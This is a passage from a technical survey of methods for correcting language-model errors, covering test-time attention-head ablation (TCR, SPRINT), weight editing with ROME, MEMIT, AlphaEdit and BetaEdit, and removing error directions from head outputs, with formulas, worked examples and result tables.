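Another study shows what permanent removal of such heads would cost. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed single heads in the same model while it solved problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition questions. Li and colleagues list eight heads in this model as candidates for switching off, and five of them are in layer 0, the first layer. These are the scores without each one:

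| Head removed from layer 0 | Algebra | Number theory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% |
| Head 1 | 85% | 82% |
| Head 3 | 2% | 0% |
| Head 6 | 63% | 45% |
| Head 7 | 96% | 84% |
| Head 15 | 81% | 77% |

Head 7 is the only head that could be removed without a loss. Head 3 is another of the basic heads in the coin problem, so it is a candidate for removal on some errors, even though the model can hardly do mathematics without it. Switching it off for one token should do far less damage than removing it for a whole solution, but it clearly matters when it is switched off.

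### Test-time Correction of Reasoning

Li and colleagues call their method Test-time Correction of Reasoning, or TCR. It requires some preparation:

1. Find the erroneous processing heads for the main error types in five of the seven tasks. Choose a small set of candidates that covers all of these types. The set has eight to ten heads, depending on the model.
2. Collect errors from the same five tasks. Zero each candidate in turn on every error and record which removals correct the token. Discard the few errors that no candidate corrects.
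3. Train a small language model, with half a billion parameters, to predict from the text so far which removals will work.

The main model then writes its solution as usual, with a check at each token:

4. Compute the entropy of the model's prediction, where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

5. If the entropy is 0.3 or lower, keep the token and continue.
6. If it is higher, use the small model to choose three heads. Zero each of them in a separate run and take the majority answer.

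Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all the probability on one token. If only two tokens are plausible, entropy calculated with natural logarithms passes 0.3 when the less likely token reaches a probability of about 9%.

On errors from the five familiar tasks, the trained selector for Qwen2.5 picked a head that corrected the error 79.6% of the time. Picking one of the eight candidates at random worked 42.3% of the time, so the selector typically had more than three right choices.

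### What a perfect detector adds

Li and colleagues also tested TCR with a perfect detector, which supplied the exact positions of the errors. This detector cannot be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. The table shows Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 problems per task. The last column gives an upper limit on the share of errors that the entropy threshold could catch.

| Task | Intact | TCR | TCR with perfect detector | Average entropy of errors | Errors above 0.3, at most |
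|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 48.3% | 60.4% | 81.2% | 0.097 | 32% |
| Multiplication | 43.0% | 48.2% | 58.3% | 0.200 | 67% |
| Last letters | 11.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 0.230 | 77% |
| Folder depth | 56.8% | 66.6% | 71.3% | 0.241 | 80% |
| Addition and subtraction | 39.2% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 0.178 | 59% |
| Fruit | 52.0% | 56.0% | 76.0% | 0.192 | 64% |
| Homework | 41.1% | 46.0% | 54.5% | 0.073 | 24% |

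TCR raised average accuracy by 6.8 points, from 41.7% to 48.5%. With the perfect detector, the reported average was 61.3%. Both versions choose from the same heads with the same selector, so the difference of almost 13 points comes from detection. The entropy threshold captured about a third of the possible gain in Qwen2.5 and about half in Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B.

A detector can miss errors or raise false alarms, and the final accuracies do not separate the two. The average entropies suggest that missed errors account for much of the problem. Entropy is never negative, so the share of errors with entropy above 0.3 cannot exceed the average divided by 0.3. The average for the coin task is 0.097, so at most 32% of the sampled errors are above 0.3. If those errors are typical, the detector misses at least two-thirds of the main type of error in that task.

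False alarms seem rare at the positions where these errors occur. Qwen2.5's correct predictions there had an average entropy of 0.000 on five of the seven tasks, so by the same argument the detector fires on well under 1% of those predictions. But a solution also contains many tokens where several wordings would work, and entropy can be high at those tokens without any error.

Such false alarms may explain the result of one of the paper's comparisons, in which Li and colleagues banned the model's original token and drew another instead of removing a head. This barely helped on the coin task and substantially lowered accuracy on multiplication and folder depth. If they used the same entropy threshold, many of the banned tokens were probably right, because replacing wrong tokens could hardly lower accuracy that much. Removing a head is safer in this respect, since the model can still choose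 its original token.

TCR itself rarely lowered a task's overall score. Llama 3's accuracy on counting fruit fell from 68.8% to 67.8%, a difference of one problem in 100, which could easily be chance. But overall scores do not measure how many correct steps TCR broke.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroes groups of heads on 1,000 predictions that the model originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong, then counts the changes in each set, using random heads as a control. Running TCR on two such sets, with and without its detector, would measure the detector's false alarms separately from the damage they cause.

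### Errors the model is sure about

Entropy cannot reveal an error that the model makes with confidence. Qwen3-8B, the newest of the four models, had an average entropy of 0.000 on its errors in joining letters, and TCR raised its accuracy on that task by only 0.5 points. On its multiplication errors, the average entropy was 0.059, and TCR raised accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 22.4 points with the perfect detector.

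*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) targets overconfident errors without a detector. Its method switches off the same heads on every input, so it again risks damaging correct answers.

A detector could also use the model's internal activity. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) looks for incorrect reasoning in the outputs of individual heads, based on the expectation that these outputs drift towards an error subspace when the reasoning goes wrong. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that many heads encode whether an attempt is correct, but very few carry this information to the output. Monitoring a head might therefore be useful even if removing it is not, because a detector only needs to read the information in the head.

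Even with a perfect detector, Qwen2.5 failed on almost 40% of the problems, and Llama 3 stayed at 0% accuracy on multiplication. The method does not target some types of error, and the selector sometimes picks heads whose removal does not help.

### A different head for each mathematics question

TCR decides whether to intervene at each token. Nguyen and colleagues choose one head to remove for a whole question. Their starting point was that removing different heads helps with different kinds of mathematics. These are some of the results from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct:

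| Head removed | Geometry | Counting and probability | Precalculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 63% | 66% |
| Head 2 | 54% | 66% | 68% |
| Head 7 | 61% | 66% | 59% |
| Head 9 | 54% | 82% | 59% |

Removing head 9 raised the score in counting and probability by 19 points but lowered the score in precalculus by seven. Part of this is probably luck. Each counting and probability problem is worth about 2.6 points, so the gain amounts to about seven problems, and head 9 was the best one to remove for that subject out of the layer's 12 heads. Removing almost any head will change a few long solutions, some of them for the better. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the best removal beat the intact model in all four models they tested, but luck could account for some of those gains too.

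Their method, SPRINT, tests whether the useful head can be predicted from the question. They took 60 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each missing one head, and recorded which versions solved each of 1,500 training questions. SPRINT then learns a vector $v_j$ for each head and a vector $q_i$ for each question, which it computes from the question's text. The main part of the loss for a question is

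$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}_i^+} e^{-\|q_i - v_j\|^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|q_i - v_j\|^2}}$$

where $\mathcal{M}_i^+$ contains the heads whose removal led to a correct answer. Minimising this moves the question's vector close to those heads and away from the others. A second term pushes apart the vectors of heads whose removal has similar results, so that the method does not keep choosing near-duplicates. For a new question, SPRINT removes the head with the nearest vector.

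To get several answers, the method removes each of the $N$ nearest heads separately and generates one solution per removal. On MATH500 and GSM8K, this beat both ordinary random sampling and removing randomly chosen heads for nearly every $N$, with the largest gains when $N$ was four or less. The advantage over random heads suggests that the question's text contains some information about which removal will help.

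SPRINT has no detector, so it removes a head even when the intact model would have answered correctly. Because it produces several answers, it also needs a way to pick the right one. Nguyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the $N$ answers was correct, which assumes that the right answer is always picked. A user without an answer key would have to vote among the answers or rank them with another model, and could lose part of the gain.

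### Extra computation and new tasks

Whenever TCR intervenes, it runs the selector and then the main model three more times. These runs can take a lot of computation late in a long solution. A language model normally stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them. But many of the candidate heads are in the first few layers, and zeroing one of them at every token changes almost all of those results, so the model has to process the whole text again.

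SPRINT's heaviest computation is generating its training data. Each of 60 versions of the model has to attempt 1,500 questions, which gives 90,000 solutions, and a different model would need its own set.

TCR raised accuracy more than simply training the model on the same errors. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 to produce the right tokens at those positions, its average accuracy rose to only 43.9%, compared with 48.5% with TCR.

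TCR had mixed results on the fruit and homework tasks, which Li and colleagues had kept out of both the search for heads and the selector's training. It raised Qwen2.5's average on these two tasks from 46.6% to 51.0%, but the selector's success rate fell from 79.6% to 53.4%. For one of the other models, the selector's success rate fell from 80.8% to 35.5%, not far above the 27.0% that random choice achieved.

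The gains were smaller on more natural problems. On Big-GSM, a set of multi-step word problems, TCR raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 52.7% to 54.4% and Phi-3's from 52.5% to 53.9%. The seven main tasks use artificial problems, and their prompts include worked examples that encourage a standard solution format. Errors therefore recur at predictable places, which may not happen with ordinary questions.

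A simpler version also helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to check and revise its own reasoning. Li and colleagues switched off one head per task whenever entropy exceeded 0.4. Average accuracy on three tasks rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the solutions became 13.6% shorter, which would offset some of the extra computation. They chose each head using errors from the same task they tested it on, so this result doesn't show whether the benefit transfers to other tasks.

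## Editing parameters instead of deleting heads

Deleting a head removes its output on every input. Editing a weight matrix can be more selective, changing the output for chosen inputs while ideally preserving it for others. Researchers have developed such edits mainly to change the facts a model states, mostly by altering MLP layers. But the model uses the same matrix for many facts, so an edit can also break correct answers.

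### Changing one fact with ROME

An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the residual stream at a token into a vector $k$, called a key. The second, $W$, turns the key into a value, $v = Wk$, which the layer adds back to the residual stream. (These keys and values are different from those in attention heads.) At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower, and the value carries information about it, such as its location.

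Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it takes three steps:

1. Compute the key $k_*$ for "Eiffel Tower", averaged over texts that put different words before the name.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a".
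3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it measures how strongly keys from ordinary text point along each direction. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is a single column times a single row.

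Every other input passes through the new matrix too. If its key is $k$, its value changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for the edited fact's key and 0 for a key with no overlap. A key with an overlap of 0.5 receives half of a change meant for a different fact.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that keys have two dimensions and the value is a single number whose sign decides between two answers. The matrix is $W = (1, 1)$. The edit should change the value of the fact with key (1, 1) from +2 to −2 and leave two other facts at +1. Ordinary text uses the first dimension more than the second, so $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

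| Key | Before | After an edit that ignores $C$ | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited fact | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | −2.2 |

Both other keys have a plain overlap of 0.5 with the edited key, so an edit that ignores $C$ flips both answers. ROME changes the overlaps to 0.2 and 0.8. It protects the direction that ordinary text uses most and does more damage along the other direction. That is a sensible tradeoff over many inputs, but it still breaks the fact with key (0, 1).

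Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so most pairs overlap far less. Meng and colleagues tested single edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a dataset they built to test such edits. The new answer became more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they paraphrased the question. They also checked facts about other subjects that share the original answer. The model preferred the right answer to the inserted one on 78.1% of these before an edit and on 75.4% after. Single edits therefore broke at least 3.5% of the answers about other subjects that had been right.

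A ROME edit also works in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in another city does not change its answer when a prompt names Seattle and asks for the city's landmark.

### Thousands of facts with MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to large batches of facts. Their method, MEMIT, adds this matrix to $W$:

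$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Each column of $K_1$ is the key of one new fact, and the matching column of $R$ is the difference between the desired value for that key and its current value. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that is typically 15,000. ROME enforces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against changes to everything else. A larger $\lambda$ protects existing knowledge better but makes the edits weaker.

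MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order, at each step dividing the change still needed equally among the layers left to edit.

The researchers inserted 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. Accuracy on those questions rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, while accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model answered only 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones correctly.

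### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Both methods edit layers chosen partly by causal tracing. This procedure adds noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activity in one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, restoring middle MLP layers at the last token of the name had an especially large average effect.

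In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps with individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the layers. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the maximum possible rise.

Strong tracing effects generally did not predict successful edits, although they should if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8%.

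One reason is that editing worked almost everywhere. The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues suggest that information accumulates across layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They also tried erasing facts, which is closer to deleting an error. Across all the kinds of edit and editing methods they tested, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. (The sign errors in Phi-4, which were easy to locate but hard to steer, point the same way.)

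In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied related models that start from a masked answer and fill it in over several steps. They compared the strength of tracing at each depth with the success of MEMIT edits there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers that had looked unimportant in tracing.

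Two other ways of locating facts, one of which zeroes groups of MLP layers, agreed closely with tracing in both models, so faulty tracing does not explain the result for Dream. An ablation can correctly show which layers a model needs and still be a poor guide to where an edit will work. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo averaged over facts before comparing layers. An average can identify a good region for edits without predicting which layer is best for editing a particular fact.

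### Keeping edits out of directions already in use

Edits made one after another can add up to serious damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models' accuracy on neighbouring facts got steadily worse as ROME or MEMIT edits accumulated. The models also lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

The main response is AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of knowledge to preserve. AlphaEdit computes a projection matrix $P$ that removes every direction these keys use, so that $PK_0 = 0$. It then applies $\Delta P$ instead of $\Delta$:

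$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In theory, the preserved values stay exactly the same, however large the edit is. The directions $P$ leaves available are called the null space of the preserved keys.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the preserved keys use only the first dimension. The edited matrix is then (1, −3). The fact with key (1, 0) stays at +1, an improvement on ROME's +0.2, but the fact with key (0, 1) falls to −3. The guarantee covers only knowledge that the preserved keys represent.

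Some edits also leave little room to work in. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the projection can weaken an edit whose own key lies largely in the preserved directions. For a first, single edit, AlphaEdit's formula delivers this share of the intended change:

$$\frac{k_*^\top P k_*}{k_*^\top P k_* + \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ penalizes large updates. If it is 0.1, the key (1, 1) gets 91% of its change, but the key (1, 0.1) gets only 9%. This is entanglement again, because the method protects right answers by leaving out most of a correction that would need the same direction.

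*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) also raises the concern that the available space may run out as edits accumulate.

### The protection leaks

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) identified a more basic problem. Ordinary keys usually make at least slight use of every direction, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats rarely used directions as if they were unused. As a result, each edit slightly disturbs the preserved knowledge, and the disturbances accumulate. Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the disturbance was often larger for AlphaEdit than for methods without a guarantee of preserving knowledge, such as MEMIT.

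Their own method, BetaEdit, restores a penalty for disturbing preserved knowledge. It also extends the projection to protect earlier edits and recomputes it about every 1,000 edits. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer after CounterFact edits made one at a time. All three methods include a term that protects earlier edits.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
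| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

On two of the three models, MEMIT's softer penalty lasted longer than AlphaEdit's projection. Liu and colleagues proved that protecting earlier edits also reduces the total change to the weights, assuming that the edits do not oppose each other. Without this protection, edits with overlapping keys keep changing the matrix in the same directions.

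BetaEdit preserved general ability much better than it preserved related facts. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 still scored 57.4% on MMLU, compared with 10% for a collapsed model. But its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 21.8% to 10.2%, so the edits broke more than half of the answers it had got right. Checking only MMLU would miss most of that damage.

Other successors also update the protected space during editing. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) recomputes the projection at every step for edits in several languages, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes EvoEdit, a method that lets the null space change.

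### An independent test of AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the official code on the original models and on newer ones. These are their results before and after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Model | Prefers the new answer | Neighbouring facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% → 99.3% | 89.5% → 69.0% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% → 99.8% | 83.4% → 75.7% |
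| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% → 99.5% | 78.1% → 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7% → 99.8% | 84.0% → 80.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8% → 45.3% | 86.1% → 55.2% |

The first column reproduces AlphaEdit's success on the three original models. The second shows that the edits broke at least 23% of Llama 3's correct answers about neighbouring facts, even at a scale where the method works as intended.

Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit's formula does not account for this rescaling, and Suresh and Hariharan think that is why the method failed on Gemma 2. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that model scored close to chance on the same test before any editing, so the result is weak evidence about the method.

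As the number of edits rose to 10,000, Llama 3's performance declined far more than GPT-J's. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also did much worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

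Four models dropped to about 48% or 49% on the inserted facts at 5,000 edits, yet GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan cannot tell whether that recovery is real. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits, so the dip may be an artefact, although the two teams used different batch sizes. Both teams agree that thousands of edits badly damage Llama 3.

### Why test scores can look too good

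The way researchers score an edit can hide a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one. A model that produces nonsense would pass this test about half the time, so Llama 3's 49% success rate at 5,000 edits probably means the model had collapsed. Liu and colleagues required the new answer to be the most probable one, and the score under their rule was 0%.

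Unrelated questions are also a weak test, so MEMIT's nearly unchanged score on those in zsRE is only weak evidence that it did no harm. The ROME paper had warned that zsRE's measure of side effects is insensitive, because damage is more likely to appear on closely related subjects. Consistent with this, Llama 3's accuracy on unrelated questions in the reproduction rose slightly after 2,000 zsRE edits, from 31.9% to 32.9%, but its score on neighbouring facts fell by 20 points after 2,000 CounterFact edits.

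Most benchmarks score a few words rather than a whole passage. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models with scores near 99% often wrote incoherent text. A bug in the official code for generating text probably caused part of the problem. Replacing that code fixed the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones, and the researchers could not tell whether editing or another bug caused the remaining incoherence.

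The inserted answers are unusually short as well. About 98% of CounterFact's answers are a single token in LLaDA's vocabulary. Park and Jo tested longer ones, with 200 facts for each length:

| Answer length | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA | LLaDA with their correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 98% | 92% | – |
| 2 tokens | 95% | 60% | 87% |
| 3 tokens | 92% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 tokens | 89% | 27% | 73% |

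MEMIT searched for a value that worked when LLaDA's whole answer was masked. But LLaDA fills in its answer gradually, and the edit often stopped working once part of the answer was filled in. The corrected method includes partly completed answers in the search. Edits to Llama 3, which writes from left to right, lost much less of their effect.

CounterFact and zsRE usually give each edit a different subject, so their keys overlap little. Liu and colleagues tested edits with overlapping keys by attaching each one to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer only 54.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% when they attached the edits to the subject. After 2,000 edits, the model had collapsed, while edits attached to the subject still worked 95.6% of the time. This is good evidence that overlapping keys cause much of the damage. Correcting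 several facts about one person could cause the same problem.

### Editing attention weights

Early experiments discouraged researchers from editing attention. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) compared edits to attention matrices with edits to MLP matrices in the same layers, and the attention edits consistently did worse.

In their work on ROME, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of every head in one late layer to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then completed the original sentence with "Rome", but still called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it was. A ROME edit changed both answers. They interpret this to mean that middle MLP layers recall a fact and later heads only read it out. However, the two edits differed in method as well as location, so the failure may partly reflect the fine-tuning.

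After an edit to an MLP layer, a model still relies heavily on attention heads to produce the new answer. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, examined models after several kinds of edit and found that attention in the middle and late layers was mainly responsible for promoting the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. An MLP edit can therefore change what many heads pass on without altering their weights. Edits can also cause errors on facts that should not change, and *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) links some of these errors to excessive attention after the edit.

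Some newer methods edit attention directly. A head's output matrix $W_O$ is linear, like $W$ in an MLP layer, so the same kind of formula applies, with the information the heads have collected as the key. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) applies a MEMIT-style update to both attention and MLP weights. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) does the same but multiplies the attention update by $\alpha$ and the MLP update by $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ based on how much each kind of layer contributes to recalling facts. Leaving attention unchanged is still common, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does in its editor for diffusion models.

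These methods insert facts by changing whole attention layers, so they don't show whether editing one head can remove a wrong dependency and keep the right ones. The closest result so far comes from the LLaVA adapter confined to 32 chosen heads, but that adapter also shortened the captions.

The number head in Pythia-1b shows why such an edit may be hard. If the head does mix plural signals from the subject and the distractor into one dimension, an edit to $W_O$ that acts only on that dimension would scale both signals by the same factor, so it would be no more selective than scaling the head. An edit could be more selective only if the head also collects information about which noun the signal came from.

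Changing the query or key matrices could instead reduce the head's attention to the distractor. But ROME's formula does not apply to these matrices, because they affect the head's output through softmax, which is not linear. Reducing attention to one word also increases attention to the others.

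## Separating the signals inside a head

A head's output is a vector with many dimensions. If the right and wrong signals point in different directions, researchers can remove the wrong one and leave most of the output unchanged. How well this works depends on the angle between the two signals and on finding a direction that marks the error.

### Removing one direction

Let $h$ be the head's output and $w$ a vector of length one that points along the wrong signal. Projection removes that direction:

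$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

This is the subtraction from the sign-error study with $\alpha = 1$, applied to a head instead of an MLP layer. It leaves anything at right angles to $w$ unchanged.

As an invented example, suppose the head's output has two dimensions and the head contributes the first coordinate minus the second to the margin. The right signal points along (1, 0) and the wrong signal along (0, 1), so they are perpendicular. On an error, the head writes two units of the right signal and three of the wrong one. On a correct answer, it writes only two units of the right signal.

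If the wrong signal is instead (−0.6, 0.8), it points partly against the right one. The table shows what removing the wrong direction does in each case.

| Case | Output | Adds to margin | Output after removal | Adds to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles, error | (2, 3) | −1 | (2, 0) | +2 |
| Right angles, correct answer | (2, 0) | +2 | (2, 0) | +2 |
| Tilted, error | (0.2, 2.4) | −2.2 | (1.28, 0.96) | +0.32 |
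| Tilted, correct answer | (2, 0) | +2 | (1.28, 0.96) | +0.32 |

With the tilted signal, the removal still helps on the error, but the right signal loses 84% of its effect. If the rest of the model contributes −1 on the correct answer, the margin falls from +1 to −0.68 and the model gets the answer wrong. Overlap is not always harmful, since a tilt the other way, to (0.6, 0.8), would slightly raise the right signal's +2 effect on the correct answer. If the signals are exact opposites, removing one removes the other completely.

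Someone who knows both directions can do better than projection. In the tilted case, only the wrong signal affects the second number, so dividing 2.4 by 0.8 shows that the output contains three units of it. Subtracting three units of (−0.6, 0.8) leaves (2, 0), with the right signal intact. But the closer the signals are to opposite, the smaller the divisor and the more the division magnifies any noise. A real head also carries other signals, and some of them may affect the second number too.

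### A subspace for wrong reasoning

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* looks for error directions by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Its method, MAGS, has five steps:

1. Sample up to eight solutions to each problem, and keep the problems that have both a right and a wrong one.
2. For each head, average its output over all the tokens of the right solutions, do the same for the wrong ones, and subtract.
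3. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences across problems. They form the rows of a matrix $B$ and span the head's error subspace.
4. As the model writes a new solution, measure how far the head's output $a$ lies, within this subspace, from its average $\mu$ over right solutions.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold set on right solutions, correct the output:

$$a' = a - \alpha\,B^\top B\,(a - \mu)$$

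With $\alpha = 1$, the correction replaces the part of the head's output that lies in the error subspace with the average of that part over right solutions. This amounts to mean ablation of a few dimensions of one head, only at selected tokens. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem makes sense because it cancels whatever the topic contributes to both.

The researchers tested how well the distance detects wrong solutions in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using held-out problems. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random wrong solution scores higher than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Few heads carried the signal, and the researchers highlight those that scored above 0.65. That threshold is low, because at 0.65 a right solution still outscores a wrong one about a third of the time.

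Length could also explain part of the result. Each solution's score was its highest value at any token, so longer solutions had more chances to score high. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, they would score higher even without any special drift. The test also labelled whole solutions, so it cannot show that the drift begins where the reasoning goes wrong.

Correcting just one to three heads nevertheless raised accuracy on all four benchmarks in both models:

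| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4b |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8% → 53.0% | 61.4% → 64.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.0% → 86.7% | 89.9% → 91.3% |
| HumanEval | 56.1% → 60.4% | 56.0% → 60.4% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 56.2% → 57.4% | 58.7% → 60.4% |

The largest gain, on MATH-500, is 26 problems out of 500, or 5.2 points. It comes from the best of the settings the researchers tried on that benchmark, and the weaker settings gained 1.4 to 2.4 points. The 95% confidence intervals before and after overlap in every row, but the effect could still be real. Both versions were tested on the same problems, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive. It would also give the repair and breakage rates, which the paper does not report.

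An older method, Inference-Time Intervention, shifts head outputs by a fixed vector throughout the solution. On HumanEval it cut Gemma's accuracy from 56.0% to 46.3%, so the more selective correction seems less harmful. But the researchers ran the older method on 24 to 96 heads, which may explain some of the drop. They also did not try a random subspace of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much the learned directions matter.

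### Why the minus direction did not work the same way

In the sign-error study, subtracting a "minus" direction removed correct minus signs along with wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether another direction separates the correct signs from the wrong ones.

The most obvious reason for the different outcomes is that the directions represent different things. The minus direction seems to mark only which sign the model is writing, not whether it is correct, whereas MAGS built its directions from the difference between right and wrong solutions.

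The two studies also looked at different stages of the computation. Agarwal and colleagues intervened in late MLP layers at the token before the sign, where the model may already have reduced the problem to a choice between plus and minus. A head acting elsewhere in the solution could still carry information about whether the reasoning makes sense.

However, MAGS averages over whole solutions, including the text after the mistake. Its subspace may therefore partly reflect the consequences of an error, such as a calculation that no longer works out. Such a signal could help a model detect the error and recover, but it would not distinguish a wrong minus sign from a correct one before the model writes it.

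The results may also differ less than they appear to. The sign study counted broken correct answers separately, and MAGS might look worse if someone did the same for it. A good test would build error subspaces from solutions that all have a minus at the marked position, half correct and half wrong, and try the correction on new examples of both kinds.

### Splitting what the heads write

Sparse autoencoders can suggest directions without anyone labelling solutions as right or wrong. They rewrite an attention output as

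$$h = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions, most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any given input, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. To remove feature $j$, one can subtract $f_j d_j$ from the real output and keep $\varepsilon$. This avoids the cost of an imperfect reconstruction, but part of the wrong signal may remain in $\varepsilon$ or in other features.

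Kissane and colleagues found features for nearby context, distant context and copying in attention outputs. These features helped explain why a model has several seemingly redundant induction heads. Some of the heads respond to long matching passages and others to short ones. A selective repair would need to make this kind of distinction, although the researchers used it to explain behaviour, not to correct an error.

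Replacing real activity with the reconstruction can make a model's predictions worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did this at one layer of GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. That experiment did not target attention outputs, which may be even harder to reconstruct. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that attention outputs are challenging for these methods because they are concentrated in relatively few dimensions.

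Other methods split the attention computation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* trains many simple units to replace an attention layer, with only a few active at once. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) splits the matrix that determines where a head attends. It argues that a head often responds to a particular pair of directions, one in each token, and can detect more such pairs than it has dimensions. If a number head used different pairs for the subject and the distractor, one might remove only the distractor's pair. Some heads, such as those that detect whether two tokens are identical, do not fit this description.

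### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the weights of their small model, which has 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

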